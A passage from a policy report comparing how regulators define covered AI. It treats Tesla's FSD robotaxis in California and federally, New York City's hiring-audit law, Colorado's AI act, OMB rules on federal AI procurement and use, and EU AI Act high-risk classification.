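A stoppage occurs when a car gets stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help. Permission can also take months. On 28 January 2026, Waymo asked to expand its service, then added to its application in May and received approval on 14 August, according to the CPUC's disposition letter (2026).

Some of this difference is justified. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stranded in traffic lanes and junctions, because they sent more requests for remote help than the company's staff could handle. Tesla says its cars finished every ride that day. A human driver can deal with a dark traffic light, so the CPUC has less reason to track stranded Teslas. The driver's presence is a weaker reason not to collect data on collisions or on how often drivers have to correct the software.

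The CPUC asked in August 2025 whether it should regulate Level 2 systems in paid rides. Tesla supports training for drivers and advance notice to passengers, but opposes extra insurance and a requirement to get each passenger's consent before the driver turns on FSD. Waymo proposed that companies using Level 2 should not call their services "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla replied in February 2026 that this was unnecessary because the DMV can already punish misleading advertisements. The DMV had found against Tesla under its advertising rules two months earlier.

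### Federal powers at every level

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, can investigate defects and order recalls in motor vehicles at every level of automation, so it does not need to decide whether a Tesla is autonomous before it acts. Its Standing General Order also requires crash reports for automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems, as the summary of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 572* (2025) explains. The bill proposed separate crash reports to California for driver assistance systems, which would have mattered most if the federal order had lapsed.

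By October 2025 Tesla had filed three federal reports about incidents in its California ride service. In one, a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path. In the other two, another vehicle hit a Tesla from behind. Tesla attributed none of the three incidents to FSD.

The public often learns much less. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem in later filings. "Engaged" also doesn't necessarily mean that the system was in use at impact, since the order covers systems in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. In one fatal case, federal crash investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD, according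 to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026).

NHTSA has two large investigations into FSD:

- **Poor visibility.** This covers about 3.2 million cars and began in October 2024. NHTSA linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to FSD's failure to detect that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. It judged that Tesla's software update would have changed the outcome in only three of them. In March 2026 the case reached the last stage before a possible recall order.
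- **Traffic violations.** This covers 2.88 million cars and began in October 2025. NHTSA started with 58 reports of cars running red lights, changing into oncoming lanes and similar errors. They included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua article in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026).

These powers mean that FSD is regulated, but they apply mostly once cars are on the road, and the visibility case took seventeen months to reach its final stage. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, as Tesla did for the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

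NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial rides in the vehicle in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how much Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the vehicle. Zoox, whose taxi also lacks conventional controls, obtained a federal exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In October, NHTSA also began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, but it has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

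### California at the end of 2026

Tesla does accept the autonomous category where it wants to remove the driver. It told the CPUC that its Austin service was "autonomous" in the same filing that described its Bay Area cars as Level 2. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) authorised it to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in and around Las Vegas in its first year. In New York, however, Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that the city's transport department said Tesla needed no permit for Cybercabs with a steering wheel and a supervising driver. Waymo had gone through an extensive approval process to test in the city.

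California tightened its rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 and opened its roads to heavy driverless trucks. A manufacturer of light vehicles must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). The new rules don't change the status of Level 2 systems. Classifying its software as Level 2 may eventually delay Tesla, because the miles its Bay Area drivers cover at that level probably won't count towards either total.

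EVXL reported in March that Tesla had not applied to the CPUC for an autonomous vehicle permit. In August, Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* still described the service as running on the charter permit. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated article consistent with the earlier reports, states that Tesla was still not on the CPUC's list of autonomous permit holders in early December. It adds that the CPUC had just made it easier for autonomous operators to serve airports. Tesla had been picking up passengers at San José's airport since October 2025, because the old restrictions did not apply to a car with a driver.

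The CPUC's questions about Level 2 remain open. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision from September, dealt with airports, exemptions and other rules for companies already in the autonomous programme, and kept the wider proceeding open. It also cited a law that lets the CPUC do whatever is "necessary and convenient" to supervise charter carriers. The CPUC could probably use that power to make Tesla report collisions and driver interventions without deciding that its cars are autonomous. The CPUC seems to have the power to require these reports and has spent more than a year considering whether to use it, so their absence is not a regulatory gap.

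## Hiring software under New York City's audit law

New York City's law on hiring software applies only if the software has enough influence over the people who choose whom to hire. Similarly, California's autonomous vehicle rules do not apply to a Tesla as long as a person has to supervise it. Under the New York law, the employer judges how much influence the software has, and outsiders usually can't check that judgment.

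Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it only on 5 July. The department spent the months in between finishing its rules, including a definition of the software the law covers.

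### The audit, the summary and the notice

An employer may use a covered tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share to get an "impact ratio". In the city's example, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 82 of 190 Hispanic women (43.2%), so the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.83. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but it need not cover age or disability.

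Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. It must also explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

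The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### Three situations that count

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool broadly. The definition covers any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, but only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about whom to hire or promote. Spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets are excluded if they do not support such decisions.

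"Substantially assist" could describe almost any useful software, so the DCWP narrowed it by rule. An employer's use of an output now counts only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the output alone and considers nothing else
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision

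The department's first draft, in September 2022, also covered outputs that "modify" such a conclusion. That word would have covered nearly any score that changed a manager's mind a little, and the department removed it in December after employers, software developers and campaigners had commented. But in the final rule, the department also dropped a technical condition about how developers refine their models, which brought more kinds of software within the law.

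### One score under different weights

Suppose an employer combines a software score for each candidate's résumé with marks for an interview and a work test. A woman gets 20 out of 100 from the software but 80 from the people who marked her interview and test. She needs a total of 65 to get the job.

| Criteria and weights | Her total | Does the software have the most weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé score 40%, interview 30%, work test 30% | 56 | Yes |
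| One third each | 60 | No |
| Résumé score 40%, combined interview and test mark 60% | 56 | Arguably not |

She fails each time, and would have passed each time with a software score of 80. Under the first set of weights, the employer needs an audit. With equal weights, the same software falls outside the second situation, because the rule requires the output to have more weight than "any other criterion". The third row uses the same arithmetic as the first. The rule does not specify how to count criteria, so an employer might avoid the audit by recording two marks as one.

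The law can still cover the software when the weights are equal. If the employer uses the résumé score alone to decide who gets an interview, the first situation applies at that stage, whatever happens later. In a similar example from the city's rules, an employer needs an audit for a tool that only screens résumés early on. The third situation would apply if a manager chose the woman and the company then used her low score to reverse the decision.

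A score's formal weight can also be a poor guide to its influence. If interviewers give almost everyone between 70 and 75 while the software's scores range from 20 to 95, the software will largely determine the ranking even if its scores count for only a third of the total.

Whether the city's rule covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it within its own hiring process. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers could use identical models and have different duties, and that a job seeker could encounter the same tool twice but be protected by an audit only once. The employer decides whether its own use is covered, much as providers of hiring systems initially classify their own products under the EU AI Act.

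### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and the researchers then checked the students' findings. The sample consisted mainly of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus some large internship providers.

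| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not apply for any, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. But audits were rare in other searches too. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit report they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

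These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a public audit may be ignoring the law or unaware of it. It may also use no such software, still be looking for an auditor, or have concluded that its tool isn't covered. An outside observer can't tell these cases apart, and so can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The study calls this "null compliance".

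The employers' explanations suggest that many relied on the definition. When the researchers wrote to employers to check their findings, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools altogether, so some missing audits probably reflect a real change in behaviour.

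Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A fine under Local Law 144 may cost less than a discrimination lawsuit in which the audit is evidence. An employer with a poor result therefore has a strong incentive to decide that the law never covered its tool.

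### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the DCWP's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes how the auditors interviewed officials, reviewed documents and called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. They also repeated the DCWP's review of 32 companies.

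The DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few, possibly in part because of problems with the helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the helpline misrouted 75% of the test calls and told one caller to complain to the employer concerned. Candidates may also not know to complain if they never learn that software scored them.

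The DCWP had found one problem in the 32 companies' audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. Some concerned the independence of the companies' auditors and the data those auditors used. The 17 are unproven, but the difference suggests that the city's checks were superficial. The DCWP had also made little use of the city's technology office when deciding whether tools met the law's definition, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

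All 32 companies had already published audits, so this comparison covers only employers that accepted that the law applied to them and cannot show how many others wrongly decided that it didn't. The state's auditors also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using such tools, which is a better way to find them.

The DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But complaints and public audits would probably be rare whether employers were obeying the law or avoiding it. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had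 found.

*Null Compliance* says that the law gives the DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that the agency could act without a complaint and rarely did. If the auditors are right, much of the problem is weak enforcement. Better enforcement would still make no difference for software that the 2023 rule deliberately left out.

The department has since become more active overall. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, has more money and staff and a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, but it also lists pricing, subscriptions and customer service among the department's targets, so it is unclear how much of the extra effort will go into hiring. The City of New York's *Local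 Law 25 of 2026* (2026) meanwhile requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, covering important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing and lending. It applied to systems whose output helped to make the decision and could change the outcome. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act on 14 May, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), more than two and a half years after the first was passed. Businesses have objected to the costs and deadlines as well as the scope, so an unclear category probably explains only part of the delay.

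Under Colorado's new act, a system must "materially influence" a decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must also affect the outcome. The woman's résumé score would probably meet both conditions even with only a third of the weight, since a higher score would have got her the job. The act gives people rights to information, correction and human review and, unlike New York's law, does not depend on a published bias audit.

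An outsider would still struggle to prove that a score affected the outcome. Colorado's attorney general has proposed a rule that addresses this. According to Crenshaw, the draft of 6 October presumes that an AI system's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information. The employer would therefore have to produce the evidence, which is reasonable because it has the records.

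Colorado's AI rules were still a draft at a public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups wanted more time, while the privacy group EPIC and two other campaign groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended after xAI challenged the 2024 act in court, although the draft rules kept the January date.

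### How much influence should count

Employers have a good case against the broadest definitions, because almost any program that sorts applications assists a hiring decision, and few companies could justify an independent audit of every search filter. A test based on how much weight a tool's output receives is fairly clear, and employers can apply it before they start using the tool.

Crenshaw also argues that Colorado's draft would reduce employers' incentive to have people review decisions at all. A trained reviewer may study an application carefully and reach the same conclusion as the software, but the draft would presume that the software influenced her. The more accurate the software, the more often this presumption would apply. The objection has some force, but a reviewer who records her reasons would give her employer the evidence to rebut the presumption.

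Critics reply that a narrow definition defeats the purpose of a transparency law. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as making employers account for how their systems treat actual job seekers. On that view, the public should know about a biased score even if it counts for only a third of the total. New York's second situation also doesn't depend on how carefully people do their part, so an interview mark that a recruiter spends ten seconds on counts as much as one that takes an hour.

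In Illinois, employers' duties don't depend on how much the AI influences a decision. Since January 2026, state law has required employers to tell employees when they use AI for hiring and other covered purposes, and has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. Such broad coverage is easier to defend when it leads to a notice rather than a yearly audit. But by June the state had postponed its detailed rules on those notices, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

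New York could also keep its definition and require any employer that scores candidates with software to publish why it thinks the audit law does not apply. Some employers already do this voluntarily. The Cornell students found statements that a company did not rely "solely" on such tools. That alone does not exempt a company, because the law also covers a tool that has the most weight. The DCWP could begin an investigation from a published mistake like this.

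## AI bought by US federal agencies

If a US federal agency decides that its software for screening job applicants is not "high-impact" AI, it has to record the reason and normally publish a summary. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies buy and use AI, imposes this requirement. New York employers, by contrast, can keep their reasons private when they decide that the city's audit law doesn't cover their software.

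Purchasing rules let a government oversee AI as a customer. An agency can refuse to buy a tool until the tool has been tested, and can require further tests and disclosures in the contract, much as NHS England set conditions for AI scribes through its supplier registry. The conditions depend on how officials label the purchase, and officials may not notice that they are buying AI. A chatbot licence is easy to recognise, but AI can also be part of a cloud service, a tool that a consultant uses to write a report, or a new feature in software the agency already has.

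### Rules for buying and rules for using

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, is one of two memoranda OMB issued on 3 April 2025, and it covers purchases. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that they extend after that date. Before asking for bids, the agency must assess whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. The contract must let the agency test the system regularly, and must bar the supplier from training public AI models on non-public agency data without consent.

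M-25-22 does not apply to "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". Congress wrote this exclusion into the Advancing American AI Act in 2022. OMB tells agencies to consider whether a product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, while one that an agency uses mainly for its AI would not. A tool that a consultant chooses to use is usually exempt too, if the contract doesn't require it. Agencies must consider whether to make bidders disclose such tools.

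OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers AI that agencies use, however they obtained it. Its scope clause does not exclude common commercial products, so a feature exempt from the purchasing rules can still be subject to the rules on use. Neither M-25-21 nor the purchasing memorandum covers AI in national security systems.

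In the autumn of 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many government purchases, added to the purchasing requirements by issuing a standard contract clause on AI, which became mandatory on 19 October. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the clause protects government data and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, an earlier draft exempted language models in common commercial products and those "incidental" to the purchase.

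### What makes a use high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, public safety, and access to housing, credit, jobs or critical government services.

OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition in policing, immigration risk assessments, federal hiring and decisions about benefits. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official notifies its chief AI officer in writing that a particular use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can later reverse that decision, and OMB can ask to see it, but the agency can classify its own use without outside approval.

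The list is also slightly circular, because it covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency that thinks its tool has a smaller role could conclude that the presumption never applied and record nothing. OMB adds to the confusion in a footnote to M-25-22 by describing the test as "the primary basis", because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis.

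Human oversight does not automatically stop an AI use from being labeled high-impact. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, says AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the result, because that review then justifies the decision. OPM considers the use high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output.

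OPM applies this view even to software that ranks job applicants, as long as an official can trace each score to the agency's marking plan and the applicant's answers. A private employer in New York City, by contrast, would need a bias audit for a score that carried the most weight, no matter how carefully its staff checked the score. OPM's views do not bind OMB, and OPM acknowledges that M-25-21 prevails if those views conflict with it.

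For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions
- write an impact assessment, have someone who did not develop the AI review it, and get an official to sign for the risk
- monitor the AI for poor performance and harm to people's rights
- train the staff who use it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
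- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and reconsider it every year.

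### An office assistant that ranks benefit claims

Suppose an update adds an AI assistant to the office suite a federal agency has used for years. Staff use the assistant to draft letters. Then a team with a backlog of disability claims asks it to rank the claims by how likely each applicant is to qualify, and starts with those at the top.

| Event | Purchasing rules (M-25-22) | Use rules (M-25-21) |
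|---|---|---|
| The agency renews the suite, which has a spelling checker | Probably exempt | Apply, but without the high-impact duties |
| An update adds the assistant at no extra charge | Probably still exempt | The same, while staff use it for routine drafting |
| Instead, the agency buys the assistant under a separate new contract | Apply, because AI is its main purpose | The same |
| The team ranks claims | No immediate change | Presumed high-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for decisions or actions |

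The ranking could still affect which purchasing rules apply at the next renewal. If the team now used its copies of the suite mainly for AI, the agency would have a weaker case for calling them ordinary office software.

The ranking is plainly a principal basis if staff approve the claims above a certain rank and reject the rest. The agency has a better argument that it isn't if staff read every file and decide each claim on the evidence, because the ranking then sets only the order of review. But an applicant near the bottom may wait months for money, and M-25-21 covers actions that materially affect access to services as well as final decisions. OPM also thinks hiring scores should count as high-impact if officials can't trace how the AI produced them. The ranking would probably count for the same reason, since a general assistant may not reliably explain why it placed one claim above another.

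The agency would then have to test an assistant it had acquired without M-25-22's contract terms. M-25-21 allows agencies to test a model they cannot inspect by sending it queries and examining the answers, so the agency could try the assistant on old claims whose outcomes it knows. But a new version of the underlying model might rank the same claims differently, and the supplier might not have to announce the change. Even for contracts that M-25-22 covers, OMB only tells agencies to consider requiring notice of new AI features.

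Agency staff may find a new use for software they already have and never tell anyone. A purchase normally passes through officials who can ask what the software is for, but a new use can bypass them. The chief AI officer may then learn about it only if the staff report it for the agency's annual inventory.

### Labels in the 2025 inventory

Agencies must list their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them report twenty common kinds of use, such as drafting documents and sorting email, collectively. But they must list every high-impact use individually, even if the AI is embedded in other software.

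The 2025 inventory contains about 3,600 individual uses, excluding those of the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69%, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%. The figures probably differ because GovExec used an early count for 2024 that omitted some agencies.

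Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 largely because it began counting research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But agencies were also adopting new tools. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that 11 agencies had reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier.

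Federal agencies labelled 445 AI uses high-impact in 2025, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, they labelled 16.5% "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", the Biden administration's similar categories. In 2025, they put another 110 uses in a new category for AI that OMB presumes is high-impact but the agency decided was not. Among the uses Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

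The share of AI uses labelled high-impact varies between agencies. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that it was 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the label to two of its nearly 450 uses. Different missions explain some of the variation. NASA has only one high-impact use, but most of its AI is still in research. The HHS figure is harder to explain, because the definition of high-impact includes effects on human health.

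One HHS office receives hundreds of forms a day about the safety of children it has released from its care. In 2024 it listed a safety-impacting AI tool that would recommend which forms to handle first. The entry for a very similar tool in the 2025 inventory mentions only extracting information and checking that forms are complete, and HHS decided that this tool was not high-impact. An outsider can't tell whether the office dropped the ranking, which would make the new label reasonable, or just stopped mentioning it, which would make the label wrong.

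HHS also plans to use generative AI for "the first cut at scoring" essays for health and nursing scholarships. It gave this tool one of the stricter labels in 2024, but in 2025 did not list it as presumed high-impact. The tool was not yet in use, so HHS could still change the label, but a low first score might well keep an applicant from getting a scholarship.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the April 2026 deadline for AI risk management (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Some had, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, while others had reclassified uses and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use just before the requirements for it take effect looks suspicious, but the deadline may also have prompted the first careful review.

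Agencies had struggled with the previous rules too. OMB gave them an extra year to bring 206 AI uses in the 2024 inventory into compliance, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Waivers under the current rules are hard to count because each agency publishes summaries on its own website.

### Missing records

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about managing risk. The agencies had already accepted that these uses were high-impact, so uncertainty about the label does not explain the gaps, and a clearer definition would not fill them. Agencies may have run tests that they did not report, but the public cannot check whether they did.

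Other omissions make it harder to check the labels. The Commerce Department left the high-impact category out of its inventory. Some agencies don't give each use a permanent number, so a renamed tool can look like a new one. These are mostly failures to follow or enforce clear instructions, which OMB could correct under its existing rules.

Records of individual decisions may also be missing. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. A list that staff rely on to rank disability claims may well be a record, but agencies can destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next document. An applicant who appealed might then find the final decision in the file but not the ranking that delayed it.

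### The case for exempting ordinary software

OMB considers it "impracticable" for agencies to report separately on every use of off-the-shelf AI. This is hard to dispute for spelling checkers and route planners, and negotiating a contract for each one would waste money that could pay for testing a benefits system. Officials also worry about delay. When OMB published the two memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of its technology office blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025).

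Starr, OPM's chief information officer, makes a similar argument about the high-impact label in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He says agencies too often assumed the label applied to any use of AI in hiring. Without a clear policy, "many people freeze", because an employee who tries a new tool risks the blame if it goes wrong, while others benefit if it works. Starr doesn't show how much AI would shorten federal hiring, which takes 87 days on average, but his account suggests that an unclear label can delay useful tools as well as oversight.

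Critics object more to exempting tools that influence decisions about people than to exempting spelling checkers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that AI summaries and recommendations about job candidates would probably greatly affect who gets hired, yet could escape the safeguards. He also pointed out that the high-impact label does not ban a tool. He had earlier complained that HHS justified some of its decisions in only two sentences, which is too little for an outsider to judge them.

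Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover the ranked disability claims. Taken literally, it might also cover the search tool that finds an applicant's file, so it would need exceptions.

OPM's approach depends on agencies having enough staff to review what the AI produces. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. If staff stop reading the files and just accept the AI's answers, the use becomes high-impact by OPM's own reasoning. The agency would then need people to test and monitor the AI when it already has too few to check the AI's work.

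## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk tier depends mainly on its intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself keep it out of the high-risk tier, whereas careful human review can keep a US federal agency's AI use out of the high-impact category. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, states the intended purpose and then works out the tier.

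The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how providers should decide whether an AI system is high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Four questions for the provider

A provider has to answer up to four questions:

1. Is the software an AI system?
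2. Is it a safety component of a product, or itself a product, that the EU safety laws in Annex I cover and that needs an outside conformity assessment?
3. Does its intended purpose include a use that Annex III lists?
4. If so, does an exception in Article 6(3) apply?

The first question determines whether software qualifies as an AI system, and the others determine how the system is classified. Software that only applies fixed rules written by a person is probably not an AI system, in which case the Act does not apply to it.

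The second question, from Article 6(1), concerns products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. If the answer is yes, the system is high-risk and the exceptions do not apply. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Nils Lölfing says that an AI medical device is normally high-risk from Class IIa upwards, where a notified body has to review it. *Risk Categorization Per the European AI Act* (Sobande and Loh, 2025) adds that a self-certified Class I device cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1). A maker that wrongly puts its device in Class I could therefore avoid both the notified body's review and the AI Act's high-risk duties.

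Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses it lists in each area are high-risk. The Commission can add uses as new risks appear, subject to conditions in the Act.

A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk tier if it meets any one of four exceptions. The examples here come from the European Commission's draft.

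| Exception | Example that qualifies | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Scheduling job interviews | Scoring or ranking candidates |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking anonymised hiring records for bias | Assessing the individual recruiters |
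| Preparing for an assessment | Converting CVs to another file format | Recommending a candidate |

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Using people's age or height to predict who will be a good employee is profiling, but merely sorting them by age or height may not be.

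### A recruitment tool with and without a score

Suppose a company sells a supermarket chain software that reads CVs and scores each applicant out of 100. The software is an AI system because it learned to score applicants from past applications. It is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment and selection, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, although it is not a product or safety component under the laws in Annex I. No exception applies, because a score is an evaluation and producing it involves profiling the applicants.

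The software would still be high-risk if a manager read every CV and gave the score only a third of the weight. The European Commission considers it enough that an evaluation "appreciably influences" the decision, whereas the test under New York's audit law is usually whether a score outweighs every other criterion.

If the company removes the score, the software only extracts degrees and job titles into a database that recruiters can search. In its draft, the Commission considers a nearly identical example exempt. (It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the exception for preparatory tasks, an error that does not change the result.) If an update later labels some applicants "high fit", the software becomes high-risk.

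| Duties | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, before sale | Manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, test accuracy, build in logging and human oversight, run a quality management system, assess conformity and register the system | Write down why the exception applies and register the system |
| Provider, after sale | Monitor the system, correct faults and report serious incidents | Give authorities the written assessment if they ask |
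| Employer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell staff and candidates about it | None of the high-risk duties |
| Both provider and employer | Support their staff's understanding of AI | The same |

The written assessment must describe the intended purpose, the Annex III use, the exception claimed and why the system does not profile people.

A recruitment provider assesses its own software. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The scoring version therefore has many more duties, but no outsider has to check either version before sale. Eglovitch includes independent conformity assessments among the high-risk duties, which is right for many medical devices but not for recruitment software.

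### appliedAI's 106 systems

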